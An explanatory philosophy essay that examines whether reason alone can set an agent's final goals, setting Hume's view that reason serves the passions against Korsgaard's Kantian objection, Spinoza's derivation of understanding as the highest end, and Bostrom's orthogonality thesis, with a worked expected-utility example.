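# Can Intellect Alone Give an Agent Its Final Goals? Hume, Spinoza and the Orthogonality Thesis

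## What does it mean for intellect to supply a goal?

An agent is anything that acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others. Agents differ in what they want, and also in how much they know and how well they reason. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether knowledge and reasoning could be enough to determine what an agent wants. Intellectualism is the view that knowledge or reason can by itself set, reveal or be the final goal of action.

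The Scottish philosopher David Hume made the classic case against the idea that intellect can supply a goal. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he argued that reason only serves wants that come from somewhere else. The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza had earlier argued, in the *Ethics* (published posthumously in 1677), that a person led by reason wants above all to understand. Followers of Immanuel Kant argue that reason can set ends in another way. Many moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, hold that reason can reveal these truths. The dispute reached the study of artificial intelligence when the philosopher Nick Bostrom claimed, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was.

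### Goals, beliefs and desires

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach something else. Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his later book on morals, imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to keep his health, and he wants health because sickness is painful. But he can't give a reason for hating pain, since he doesn't avoid it in order to get anything further. Exercise and health are instrumental goals for him, and freedom from pain is a final one. It is fairly uncontroversial that such a chain of reasons has to end somewhere, but there is dispute about what supplies the final goal.

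Instrumental goals change with beliefs about the world. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an online essay that uses "terminal value" for a final goal, describes someone who wants chocolate and takes the car keys to drive to the supermarket, then hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. The person no longer has a reason to get into the car and drive there, but still likes chocolate as much as before. Intellectualists and their opponents can agree that reasoning changes what people want in this sense, but they disagree about final goals.

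Some cases are less clear, because a means doesn't have to be a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) points out that playing one measure of a sonata is a means to playing the sonata because it is part of it. Suppose somebody wants an interesting career and works out that teaching would be one. She has acquired a new goal by thinking, and it may feel like a discovery about what to live for. But it still depends on her older, vaguer goal, so an opponent of intellectualism can accept all of this.

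The two kinds of goal rest on a distinction between belief and desire. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, explain it using intentions, which are closely related to desires. A belief aims to fit the world, so a person who finds that the world is different has to revise the belief. But someone who intends to go shopping on Wednesday and notices that he hasn't yet gone has no reason to give up the intention; he needs to go shopping. Desires seem to be like intentions in this respect, and this is a large part of why philosophers have doubted that reasoning, which is good at correcting beliefs, could produce a desire unaided. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes an account that defines desire by its role in combining with belief to produce action, regardless of how it feels.

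A utility function puts the wanting into numbers. It is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* uses the case of a sick sister. The possible outcomes are that she lives or that she dies, the possible actions are to give her penicillin or not, and the utility function assigns a real number to each outcome. Penicillin gets no number of its own. Its worth to the agent depends on how likely it makes her survival, and the usual way to work that out is to multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability given the act, then add up the results:

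Expected utility of an act = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome given the act × utility of the outcome)

On what Wallace and Kiesewetter call the maximizing conception of practical rationality, a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. If the outcomes are described fully enough, their utilities represent the agent's final goals, their probabilities represent its beliefs, and its instrumental goals follow from the two together.

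### Two things people mean by "reason"

Much confusion arises because writers use "reason", "rationality" and "intelligence" to mean different things. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. An agent can have a great deal of this skill whatever its ends are, so calling it intelligent doesn't imply that its ends are good. Other philosophers have in mind what he calls a "normatively thicker" notion, in which reason includes judging which ends are worth having as well as finding the means.

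An example that Bostrom borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows the gap between intelligence and rationality in the thick sense. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to whatever will happen to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday, even though he minds the suffering as much as anyone would when Tuesday comes. Parfit thought this preference irrational, and in the thick sense he may well have been right. But the man could be a superb planner who books his operations for Tuesdays and never makes an error in predicting consequences. Even if no one who is rational in the thick sense could have his preference, an intelligent person still might.

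The choice between the two senses is tied to a view of where "ought" comes from. Finlay (2009), in *Against All Reason?*, contrasts naturalists in Hume's tradition, who explain "ought" as a product of desires and aversions, with rationalists in Kant's, who take it to be a command of reason that doesn't depend on anyone's desires. Some Kantians go further and doubt that the thin notion can stand alone. According to *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, nobody is required to take the means to their ends unless there are also principles directing them to adopt certain ends. That objection concerns what agents ought to do, whereas intelligence in Bostrom's sense is an ability, which an agent can have whether or not it is required to use it.

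### Three questions in one

Someone who asks whether intellect can supply a goal may be asking whether reasoning can cause an agent to adopt a new final goal, or whether it can show that a final goal is correct. Or they may be asking whether understanding alone can satisfy an agent, so that one who understood enough would have what it wanted.

People understandably confuse these, because a desire normally comes with several effects at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She tends to make herself some, she finds the thought of it pleasant, and it seems to her like a good idea. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects is essential. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act to get it. On a rival theory, the disposition to take pleasure in it is central, and on another, to desire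 something is to believe it good, or for it to appear good. Someone who uses "goal" to cover all of these will tend to assume that an intellect able to supply one must supply the rest.

A person can judge that they should do one thing and still do another, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe someone who reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that they should get back to their conference paper. This example concerns a single evening, but an argument might similarly convince someone that a final goal is correct without motivating them to pursue it.

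Reasoning can also cause an agent to adopt a new final goal without showing that the goal is right. Bostrom considers an agent that loses good deals because potential partners can't trust it to keep its word. It might work out that it would do better if it honoured its commitments for their own sake and others could verify this, and so give itself that final goal. So reasoning can clearly cause a new final goal when adopting it serves an older one. The question worth arguing about is whether reasoning can do so without relying on any prior goal.

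Satisfaction is also separable from motivation. Galen Strawson, as reported in the same encyclopedia entry on desire, thought it conceivable that creatures with no disposition to act could still be pleased by some things and displeased by others. If such a creature enjoyed understanding, the enjoyment would never lead it to seek more. Pleasure in a pursuit is also weak evidence that the pursuit is the right one, since people have enjoyed all sorts of things.

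Hume denies that intellect can cause a goal or show one to be correct. On whether reasoning is itself satisfying, he remarks that reason, outside high philosophy and scholastic hair-splitting, "scarce ever conveys any pleasure or uneasiness". Spinoza comes close to holding that intellect can cause a goal and that reasoning is satisfying, since he thinks that a mind, in so far as it reasons, strives only to understand and finds its contentment there. He measures the goodness of anything by its use to the being in question. Bostrom leaves open whether intellect can show a goal to be correct, and he doesn't need a view on satisfaction, because he claims only that a high level of intelligence need not bring any particular final goal with it.

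### Same beliefs, different values

A small example makes the opposition's case clear. Suppose act X cures a disease with probability 0.8 and otherwise achieves nothing, while act Y makes 1,000 paperclips for certain. Three agents have studied the matter thoroughly and agree on all these facts.

The three agents are the curer, the clip-maker and the indifferent agent. The curer values the cure at 10 and the clips at 1, and the clip-maker has those values reversed. Both give 0 to an outcome with neither. The indifferent agent gives every outcome the same number, say 5, including the one in which nothing happens.

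| Agent | Value of cure | Value of clips | Value of neither | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curer | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Clip-maker | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 | 1 × 10 = 10 |
| Indifferent agent | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 |

The curer does X and the clip-maker does Y. (The scores rank the options open to one agent. The curer's 8 and the clip-maker's 10 are on separate scales, so comparing them means nothing.)

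New evidence can change what these agents do. If a trial showed that the treatment works only 5% of the time, X would score 0.5 for the curer, and it would make paperclips instead. The clip-maker would switch to X if the clip machine turned out to work less than 8% of the time. Assuming it values more clips more highly, it would also switch if it learned that the cured patient would go on to make 50,000 paperclips, but it would be curing the disease only to get more paperclips.

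In all of these cases, the evidence leaves what an agent wants for its own sake unchanged. The curer and the clip-maker could pool all their data, correct each other's arithmetic and agree on every probability, but one would still assign values of 10 and 1 where the other assigns 1 and 10, because better probabilities give no basis for choosing between the two value tables.

This conclusion doesn't depend on the rule that agents must maximize. Wallace and Kiesewetter note that the rule is open to doubt, since reasonable people often settle for what is good enough. An agent that accepts any act scoring at least 5 would still choose X if it had the curer's values and Y if it had the clip-maker's.

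The indifferent agent gives X, Y and doing nothing the same score of 5. Even if it is the best forecaster in the world, it has no reason to do anything, including improving its forecasts. Hume likewise observed that knowing that one thing causes another can't concern us if we are indifferent to both.

But the example assumes that values are given and are not something to be known. Evidence can therefore correct the probabilities, but it has nothing to correct in the value columns. The intellectualist rejects this assumption and holds that values can be known.

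Wallace and Kiesewetter describe a kind of realist who thinks that there are facts about what we have reason to do and that our deliberations have to conform to them. To this realist, the clip-maker's row may contain a mistake of the same general sort as putting the chance of a cure at 0.1 when it is 0.8, because the indifferent agent has a reason to cure the disease and has failed to notice it. The encyclopedia entry on instrumental rationality gives the example of a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it. He ought to press it if reasons come from desires, but presumably ought not to if they come from what is of independent value, however well his intention fits the rest of his mind.

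An intellectualist can also question what the value columns record. Some philosophers, including Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie, take a desire to be something like a perception of goodness, according to the entry on desire. On that view, the numbers record how good each outcome seems to the agent, who could be mistaken. Spinoza would object instead to the idea of an indifferent agent. He held that everything strives to persevere in its being, so no mind could start out with a row of equal numbers.

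Offering the three agents as proof that intellect can't supply a final goal would therefore beg the question. But the example does show that a realist intellectualist must establish both that there is a truth about which values are correct and that grasping it changes what the agent wants. These claims are separate, because the clip-maker could in principle come to believe, correctly, that the cure is better and still carry on making paperclips.

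## Why did Hume deny that reason can move us?

Hume thought that a realist couldn't show that reason discovers which ends are correct, or that such a discovery would change what anyone wants. In his main argument about motivation, which takes up only ten paragraphs of the *Treatise*, he sets out to prove that reason can't move us to act unaided and can't resist a passion. He is arguing against a view he attributes to most philosophers and to common opinion, that reason and passion fight for control of us and we are virtuous to the extent that reason wins.

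Hume's "passion" covers what we would now call emotions, feelings and desires, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*. His claim is therefore about wanting in general, including wants that involve no strong feeling.

### What reasoning does

Hume thought the understanding works in two ways. It compares ideas, as in mathematics, or it learns from experience how objects are connected, especially as causes and effects. Comparing ideas is the easier case for his argument, because arithmetic alone doesn't move anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to know what single sum would have the same effect, in paying a debt or going to market, as all the separate items together. If he had no debts and wanted nothing from the market, the total would be just as correct, but he wouldn't act on it.

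Hume thinks mathematics affects action only by helping us judge causes and effects. When we expect pain or pleasure from something, we feel averse or drawn to it, and the feeling spreads to whatever we believe would bring it about. Reasoning finds these causes, so when our reasoning changes, our actions change too. But Hume holds that the impulse to act comes from the expected pain or pleasure, and that reasoning only directs it. His evidence is that learning what causes what doesn't move us if we are indifferent to both the cause and the effect. For example, someone who cares nothing about hydrangeas or soil can learn that acidic soil turns hydrangeas blue and act as before.

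This observation about causal knowledge is hard to fault, but it covers only causal reasoning, just as the merchant example covers only mathematics. The conclusion that reason alone can't move anyone needs the further premise that there are no other kinds of reasoning. Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, calls this a terrible premise to use here. Anyone who believes in practical reasoning, meaning reasoning that ends in a new desire or intention, will count it as another kind and so won't grant the premise. Hume assumes the premise when he remarks that reason "is nothing but the discovery of this connexion", and he offers no argument for it in the section.

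It may be fairer to read the premise as a challenge. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of Book 3 of the *Treatise*, Hume imagines an opponent who claims that reason discovers some relation missing from Hume's list. Hume replies that he can't refute a system until somebody explains it. Similarly, an opponent who appeals to another kind of reasoning would have to explain what it infers from what, and how we could tell when somebody had done it badly. That demand seems reasonable, and Kant's followers have tried to meet it. But even if nobody could meet it, that wouldn't show that reason can *never* move us.

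Hume's own psychology also poses a difficulty for his view. We often reason our way to the belief that something will be pleasant, and he thinks this belief causes a desire for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the idea of a pleasure we expect produces the desire, and that Hume doesn't say we must first have a desire for pleasure in general. So in a mind like ours, a belief can start a new desire. Rachel Cohon reads Hume in roughly this way. *Reason, Morality, and Hume’s “Active Principles”* (2008), a commentary on her book, says that on her reading Hume denies that reason alone motivates us but allows that beliefs do.

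Hume's claim that reason alone can't move us would then have to mean that a belief about pleasure or pain moves us only because it's in our nature to respond to them. Two creatures could make the same inference, and only one might respond. This claim is weaker than the usual slogan about Hume, but it still allows for an indifferent agent, who gets the inference right and has no motive.

### Can reason at least hold a passion back?

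Having argued that reason can't produce a volition, Hume infers that it can't prevent one. To stop a passion from leading to action, reason would have to push the other way, and a push of that kind could have produced an action if it had operated alone. So if reason starts nothing, it stops nothing either. This is where he writes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". (The "ought" is odd, because he has just argued that reason couldn't be anything else. G. J. Mattey, in notes on the passage, suggests that Hume may mean only that we ought to regard reason this way.)

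The inference assumes that only a contrary push can hold something back, but brakes can stop a moving car even though they can't set a parked one going. John Locke had given reason a similar role. As Mattey summarises his view, present uneasiness generally determines the will, but we can suspend the decision when we realise that acting on it might lead to greater uneasiness. Hume denies that reason can keep the mind in suspense even for a moment. He could say that stopping to think also takes a motive, since we pause only when we care how things will turn out. That is plausible, but it repeats the argument from indifference, so his claim that reason can't oppose passion has no independent support.

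Still, people do restrain themselves, and it often doesn't feel like one emotion overcoming another. Hume explains this with calm passions, desires that disturb us so little that we know them more by their effects than by how they feel. They include instincts such as benevolence, love of life and kindness to children, along with a general appetite for good and aversion to evil. Since reasoning also disturbs us little, we mistake these desires for conclusions of reason.

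In a later dissertation on the passions, Hume gives everyday examples. People say that a man is diligent in his profession "from reason" when he has a calm desire for riches, or that he keeps to justice from reason when he has a calm regard for the public good. What we call strength of mind is the tendency of calm passions to prevail over violent ones, and nobody has it all the time.

Hume's claim that we mistake calm passions for reason is good psychology. Someone who turns down another drink probably does want something, such as a clear head in the morning. But the claim is weak evidence that reason can't move us. If we know calm passions mainly by their effects, a Humean can posit one whenever somebody seems to act on reason alone, and it's hard to see what counterexample a rationalist could offer. And if a calm desire and a judgment feel the same, we could just as easily mistake a judgment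 for a desire. Calm passions help Hume explain away the apparent conflict between reason and passion, but only once he has shown on other grounds that reason can't oppose a passion.

### Can a passion be mistaken?

In another argument, Hume calls a passion an "original existence", meaning that it isn't a copy of anything else. A man's anger no more refers to some other object than his thirst or his height does. Truth and falsehood depend on whether ideas agree with the things they copy. A passion copies nothing, so it can't disagree with the truth, and reason can't contradict it.

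Hume allows that a passion can be called unreasonable in two senses. It can rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, as when someone is afraid of a ghost, or a person acting on it can choose means that won't achieve the end. In either case the mistake is in the judgment, and the passion goes away when the judgment changes. Someone who wants a fruit because she expects it to be delicious stops wanting it when a friend convinces her that it isn't.

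Where there is no such mistake, Hume thinks the understanding can neither justify nor condemn the passion. A man could prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger without being contrary to reason. He could also choose his own ruin to spare a stranger some slight discomfort, or prefer what he admits is the lesser good for himself. Hume thinks such preferences could be monstrous without being false. He would presumably have said much the same about Parfit's man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays.

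Hume's claim that passions refer to nothing is open to doubt, since anger is usually directed at somebody and a desire for tea is about tea. Millgram asks why a mental state couldn't both represent the world and guide action, as emotions seem to do. He attributes Hume's confidence to Hume's theory of thought, which holds that ideas are something like mental pictures and are about whatever they resemble and derive from. Without this theory, there is much less reason to say that desires represent nothing.

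The theory also has an internal problem. Mattey points out that ideas copy sense impressions, which are original existences just as passions are. If a sense impression can represent an object without being a copy, perhaps a passion can too. In *Representation and Copying in Hume’s Treatise and Later Works*, Cottrell argues that interpretations which explain representation by copying don't fit Hume's account of the passions.

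A more modest version of the argument survives these objections. A desire for tea is about tea, but it doesn't imply that there is any, so an empty cupboard doesn't make the desire false. Modern theories of belief and desire still differ on whether the desire presents tea as *good* and could be wrong about that.

If Hume is right that passions can't be false, this proves more in one respect than the argument from indifference. The merchant and the indifferent observer show what two familiar kinds of reasoning fail to do, but some other kind might succeed. If reason deals only in truth and falsehood, and desires are neither true nor false, then no kind of reasoning could find a desire to be false. Even if it could be proved that curing a disease is better than making paperclips, an agent that wanted paperclips would at most have a false belief about which was better, not a false desire.

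However, this argument doesn't show that reason can't cause or remove a passion. A bruise is neither true nor false, yet a blow can cause one. Likewise, a passion can't contradict a truth, but grasping a truth might still produce or remove the passion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes Hume's point to be that reason can't create or obstruct motives *by assessing them*. We come to believe an opinion when we assess it as rational and drop it when we find it irrational, but passions can't be assessed this way. That rules out one way reason could give an agent a new final goal, but there may be others. Hume needs the argument from indifference to rule those out, and that argument has the gap Millgram identified.

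### Where the reasons run out

In the appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume approaches final goals in another way. The man who exercises for his health, and who can't say why he hates pain, might instead say that he needs his health for his work, that he works for money, and that money is the instrument of pleasure. Asking him why he wants pleasure would be just as absurd. Hume concludes that something must be desirable on its own account, because of its "immediate accord or agreement with human sentiment".

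An intellectualist should question Hume's further claim that final goals rest on sentiment. Proofs also end in axioms that nobody proves, yet most mathematicians don't conclude that we accept axioms out of sentiment. An intellectualist could say that the man who hates pain sees that it is bad, and has no further reason to give because nothing is more evident than that. Hume would probably answer that "pain is bad" only restates the man's hatred. He may be right, but the fact that the man's reasons run out doesn't show it. Nor does it exclude understanding from being a final goal, since Hume himself thought that people could love truth.

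The same appendix has a better argument, that knowing all the facts still leaves a moral judgment to be made. Someone studying triangles works out an unknown relation from known ones, but someone judging a killing has to know the relations beforehand, including which of the two men was the aggressor. Nothing is then left for the understanding to discover, but the person still has to approve or condemn.

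Oedipus killed Laius without knowing that Laius was his father, but Nero knew that Agrippina was his mother when he had her killed. In Hume's view, we detest Nero because we have feelings that he had lost, not because we have noticed some relation that he overlooked. Nero and his critics could agree on every fact, much as the curer and the clip-maker could agree on every probability.

A realist will say Nero did overlook something, namely that the killing was wrong. Hume responds by asking where this fact is and what it consists in. His question makes clear what sort of fact the realist has to defend, but it doesn't refute the realist, who may think that wrongness is a fact of its own kind.

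### The argument turned against moral rationalism

Book 3 of the *Treatise* applies the claim that reason is inert to the moral rationalists of Hume's day. They held that right and wrong consist in eternal "fitnesses" of things, which are the same for every rational being and bind even God. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* calls his reply the "Influence Argument" and sets it out like this:

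1. Moral distinctions can influence human actions.
2. Reason alone can't influence human actions.
3. Therefore, moral distinctions are not the product of reason alone.

Hume supports the opening premise by pointing out that it would be pointless to take such pains to teach morality if it had no effect, and that people often act from a sense of duty or refrain from what they think unjust.

The problem with this argument is that "influence" can be direct or indirect. Hume himself says that reason can affect conduct indirectly, by informing us of the existence of something that then excites a passion. Moral beliefs might do the same. If most people already want to do what is right, they could use reason to discover what is right, and their existing desire could then move them to do it. Both premises would then be true in a sense, and the conclusion false. To rule this out, Hume needs moral judgments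 to move people without any such desire, and the ordinary experience he appeals to doesn't settle whether they do.

He also attacks the rationalists' fitnesses directly. He says that demonstration applies to only four relations: resemblance, contrariety, degrees in quality, and proportions in quantity and number. All four hold between inanimate objects as well as between people. In his example, an oak drops a seed, and the sapling that grows from it eventually overtops and destroys the parent tree. The relations are the same as in parricide, but nobody blames the sapling. Hume considers the objection that the sapling has no will, and replies that a will is only a different cause of the same relations. This reply is too quick, because when people judge a killing, they ordinarily consider how the act relates to what the killer intended.

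Hume then considers whether vice is instead a matter of fact. He invites the reader to examine a wilful murder from every side and look for the vice. The reader finds motives, passions and thoughts, but finds the vice only by looking inward, where there is a feeling of disapproval. Hume ends the section by remarking that writers on morality slide from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be, and never explain how the second kind follows from the first.

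*Hume's Ethics* (2023) stresses that Hume still gives reason a major role in determining moral principles. In the *Enquiry*, he says that finding out which rules of justice are useful often takes very accurate reasoning.

For the question of final goals, the most important passage in the section is Hume's remark that "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." Rationalists have to identify the relations that make actions right and also prove that these relations would necessarily influence the will of every well-disposed mind, however much such minds differ in other respects. Hume thinks this proof is impossible, because we learn what causes what only from experience and shouldn't extend our conclusions beyond it. The argument works even if we grant that there are moral truths and that minds can perceive them.

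But the same principle is a problem for Hume's own claim that reason alone can never be a motive. If we can learn what causes what only from experience, then nobody can know in advance that grasping a truth couldn't move a mind. His claim would have to be a generalisation from the people he had observed. Hume can still hold the narrower but still pretty strong view that nobody can deduce that an agent will pursue what is good from the fact that it knows what is good.

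### Korsgaard's objection

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks that separating knowing from being moved helps the Humean less than it seems to. In *Skepticism about Practical Reason*, Korsgaard (1986) distinguishes "content scepticism", which is doubt about whether reason can give any substantive guidance on what to do, from "motivational scepticism", which is doubt about whether reason can move us. She argues that motivational scepticism has no independent force because it always rests on content scepticism.

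Russell sets out Korsgaard's argument in detail in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism* before rejecting it. Korsgaard agrees with Hume that a reason for action must be capable of motivating, but she takes this to mean that it must be capable of motivating *rational* people, and people aren't always rational. Someone overcome by rage or grief may fail to take an obvious and easily available means to something they want, but we don't conclude that they had no reason to take it. Similarly, an argument can be good even if somebody fails to believe its conclusion. So if reason could reach conclusions about which ends to adopt, a person unmoved by them would simply not be fully rational. A sceptic would have to deny that there are any such conclusions, which is content scepticism.

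Korsgaard adds that Hume can't make sense of the enraged person's failure, because when people don't take the means to an end, he has to say that they didn't really want the end or wanted something else more. She imagines a being that can work out the means to its ends but isn't moved by its conclusions, and she thinks it plainly lacks something.

Humeans have given different answers to this. On Millgram's reading, Hume would say that nothing is wrong with such a being. Millgram thinks Hume denied that there is any practical reasoning, whereas most people take him to hold that fitting means to ends is the only kind. On Millgram's reading, a man who wants a persimmon, knows there's one on top of the refrigerator and has no desire to fetch it has made no error. This view is strange but consistent. *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality* tries to explain the failure instead. A vivid sight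 or thought of something can give the desire for it more force than its standing strength warrants, and the person may then act irrationally by the standard of her own desires. If this is right, a Humean can allow for irrational action without giving reason any power to set ends.

Korsgaard is right that Hume's argument from indifference depends on a view about what reason can conclude. Hume holds that reason arrives only at relations of ideas and facts about causes, and he infers from this that reason can't move us. If reason can also reach other kinds of conclusions, the argument no longer establishes that claim.

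Russell replies that even if reason can tell us which ends to adopt, we would still need to know how such a conclusion sets a human body in motion. He thinks the comparison with belief fails here, because coming to believe something involves no movement. Korsgaard can point to rage or illness to explain why a reason sometimes fails to move a person, but when a reason does move someone, she says only that the person is rational.

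Russell compares Korsgaard's argument to a claim that there are cold flames which set things alight. Asked how they do it, someone making this claim replies that anything flammable must catch fire when a flame touches it, unless it is damp or something else interferes. This doesn't explain how a flame without heat could light anything. Russell charges Korsgaard with assuming the point at issue, that the conclusions of pure reason can motivate. He notes that she later acknowledged that her 1986 paper may give the impression of settling the matter by stipulation.

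The link between reasons and motivation is easier to explain on a Humean theory, because a person's reasons then depend on desires she already has. Hubin (1999), in *What's special about humeanism*, also argues against Korsgaard that Humean theories connect reasons with motivation in a unique way. Russell says his reply doesn't show that Hume was right or that no Kantian could do better.

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a reason can move an agent only by drawing on motivations that the agent already has. Korsgaard replies that every rational being's motivations may include a capacity to respond to the conclusions of pure reason. Russell thinks that this still leaves the source of the motivation a mystery. But Hume also relies on a capacity that he doesn't explain. He says that the prospect of pleasure makes us want things but never says how, so a demand for a mechanism applies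 to him as much as to Korsgaard.

The Humean has better evidence, because everyone has seen the prospect of pleasure move people, while philosophers still dispute whether a conclusion of reason has ever done so unaided. The capacity Korsgaard describes belongs to agents only to the extent that they are rational in the thick sense, which includes responding to the right ends. An agent could predict and plan very well without it. Korsgaard could call that agent irrational, but that would give us no reason to expect its goals to change.

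## How did Spinoza make understanding the highest end?

Hume and Korsgaard disagree about whether a conclusion of reason can motivate anyone, but both treat reaching the conclusion and being motivated by it as two things that need connecting. Spinoza denied that they need connecting, because he thought a mind has no will apart from its ideas. In the *Ethics* he combines this view with the theory that each thing strives to continue existing, and concludes that a person led by reason wants above all to understand.

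Spinoza modelled the *Ethics* on Euclid's geometry, proving numbered propositions from definitions and axioms. Readers cite it by part and proposition, so 3p6 is the sixth proposition of Part 3. The format is slow to read, but it lets us find the exact step where he goes from staying in existence to wanting to understand.

### Why he starts from striving

According to 3p6, each thing strives, as far as it can by its own power, to persevere in its being. Spinoza calls this striving *conatus*. In 3p7, which Bertman (1969) quotes, he adds that a thing's conatus is nothing but its actual essence, so a thing strives from the moment it exists. The claim covers trees and stones as well as people.

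Spinoza argues from two earlier propositions that each thing strives to persevere (3p6). The first is that only an external cause can destroy a thing (3p4), because the definition of a thing states what it is and contains nothing that would abolish it. The second is that two things can't belong to the same subject if one could destroy the other (3p5). He infers that each thing resists whatever could destroy it, and concludes 3p6 from this.

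A burning candle seems to be a counterexample to 3p4, though Spinoza could reply that the flame came from outside the candle's nature. The inference to 3p6 is the bigger problem. A thing might contain nothing that tends to destroy it and still do nothing to protect itself. Jonathan Bennett, in *A Study of Spinoza's Ethics* (1984), argued that Spinoza's argument supports at most the claim that if a person does something from his own nature, it helps him. Spinoza's ethics needs the converse, which is the only one of the two claims that describes a goal: if something would help a person, he tends to do it.

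Don Garrett defends the argument by focusing on the phrase "as far as it can by its own power", which translates *quantum in se est*, more literally "as far as it is in itself". On Garrett's reading, a thing is in itself to the extent that its own nature produces what happens in it. To that extent its power comes from a nature that contains nothing opposed to the thing, so that power can only act to preserve it. A stone would then strive only very slightly, since its nature explains so little of what happens to it. This makes the inference much stronger, but it depends on a metaphysics in which things are self-explanatory to varying degrees, which few people accept today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Psychological Theory* also allows that one might question the argument, but stresses how much of Spinoza's account of freedom and of good and evil depends on it.

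Spinoza calls the striving of a person's mind and body together "appetite", or "desire" when the person is conscious of it. In a note to 3p9, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Benedict De Spinoza*, he describes appetite as "the very essence of man". He adds that we judge something good because we want it, not the other way round. According to *Spinoza's unorthodox metaphysics of the will*, Thomas Hobbes also put desire before goodness, though he and Spinoza disagreed about whether there is a highest good.

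Spinoza applies this to purposes in the preface to Part 4. He thinks that saying a house exists in order to be lived in means only that somebody imagined the comforts of living in a house and so had a desire to build one. That desire is an ordinary cause of the house, and it looks like an ultimate explanation only because people generally don't know what causes their desires. So in Definition 7 he defines an end as a desire. He also thinks that good and bad aren't qualities that things have when considered alone. Music is good for someone who is melancholy, bad for someone in mourning, and neither for a deaf person.

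Hume could agree with most of this, including that ends are desires and that nothing is good apart from its relation to a being that strives. But Spinoza defines "good" as what we *certainly know* to be useful to us (Definition 1), so wanting something isn't enough to make it good. He also identifies virtue with a person's power to do things that can be understood through that person's nature alone (Definition 8). These two definitions let him bring in the intellect.

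### From persevering to understanding

For Spinoza, an adequate idea is one that the mind grasps fully through its causes. What follows from such an idea can be explained by the mind alone, so Spinoza calls the mind active. When an idea is inadequate, outside things are part of the explanation, and the mind is to that extent passive. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this is a matter of degree, and people are always partly active and partly passive.

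With that distinction in hand, the derivation in Part 4 goes roughly as follows:

1. Striving to preserve oneself is the first and only foundation of virtue, because it is a person's essence and nothing can come before that (4p22 and its corollary).
2. A person acts from virtue only in so far as he understands (4p23), so acting from virtue means preserving one's being under the guidance of reason (4p24).
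3. Nobody strives to preserve his being for the sake of anything else (4p25).
4. What we strive for from reason is nothing but understanding, and a mind that uses reason judges only what leads to understanding to be useful to it (4p26).
5. We know nothing to be certainly good except what really leads to understanding, and nothing to be certainly bad except what can prevent it (4p27).
6. The mind's greatest good is knowledge of God (4p28).

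Spinoza uses "God" to mean the eternal and infinite being "which we call God or Nature", not a person with plans. He says that this being doesn't act for the sake of any end. His argument for 4p28 is that God is the greatest thing the mind can understand, since nothing else can exist or be conceived without God. In Part 5 he adds that the more we understand particular things, the more we understand God (5p24). So someone who works out why rivers bend, or why he keeps losing his temper with his brother, is getting to know God in this sense.

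An appendix to Part 4 draws these results together. R. H. M. Elwes, in his translation of 1883, has it that the ultimate aim of a person led by reason is a desire "whereby he seeks to govern all his fellows", and that this desire leads him to an adequate conception of himself and of everything within the scope of his intelligence. That would be a startling thing for Spinoza to say, as it would make the lover of understanding a would-be ruler. But the Latin has *reliquas omnes moderari*, and *reliquas* is feminine, like *cupiditas*, the word for desire. When Spinoza means other people he uses the masculine *reliquos*, as in a note to 4p37 about someone who tries to lead others by reason. Edwin Curley's translation in *A Spinoza Reader* gets this right: it is the highest desire, by which a person strives "to moderate all the others". The passage is about how a person's desires rank against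 each other. (Whether someone led by reason would care about other people is a separate matter, and Spinoza thinks he would.)

### The dispute over 4p26

The main step in Spinoza's argument is 4p26. Its proof starts from the claims that a thing's striving is its essence and that the thing does whatever follows from that essence. The essence of reason is the mind insofar as it understands clearly and distinctly. By 2p40, only adequate ideas follow from adequate ideas, so when we strive from reason, we strive only for understanding. A reasoning mind preserves its being by striving to understand, and nobody preserves their being for the sake of anything else, so we don't seek understanding for any further end.

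Bennett's complaint about 3p6 can be extended to this proof. According to 2p40, adequate ideas *produce* more adequate ideas, but the conclusion is about what a reasoning mind *wants*. Fire produces more fire, but we don't usually say that fire is its goal. Spinoza can answer that he never claimed there was more to wanting than this. For him, an end is a desire, and a desire is a person's essence in so far as something determines it to act, so to strive for something is just to tend to bring it about by one's own nature. That makes him consistent, but it also makes "striving for understanding" weaker than having understanding as a final goal, since someone who works through a proof to win a bet ends up understanding more even though his goal was the money.

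Spinoza would say that the desire for money doesn't come from reason, and the proposition covers us only in so far as we reason. But a pianist, in so far as she plays the piano, does nothing but make music, and it doesn't follow that music is her highest goal, since she may play to pay the rent. Spinoza can get from "reason strives to understand" to "understanding is the highest end of a person led by reason" only if he identifies the person with her reason much more closely than we identify a pianist with her playing.

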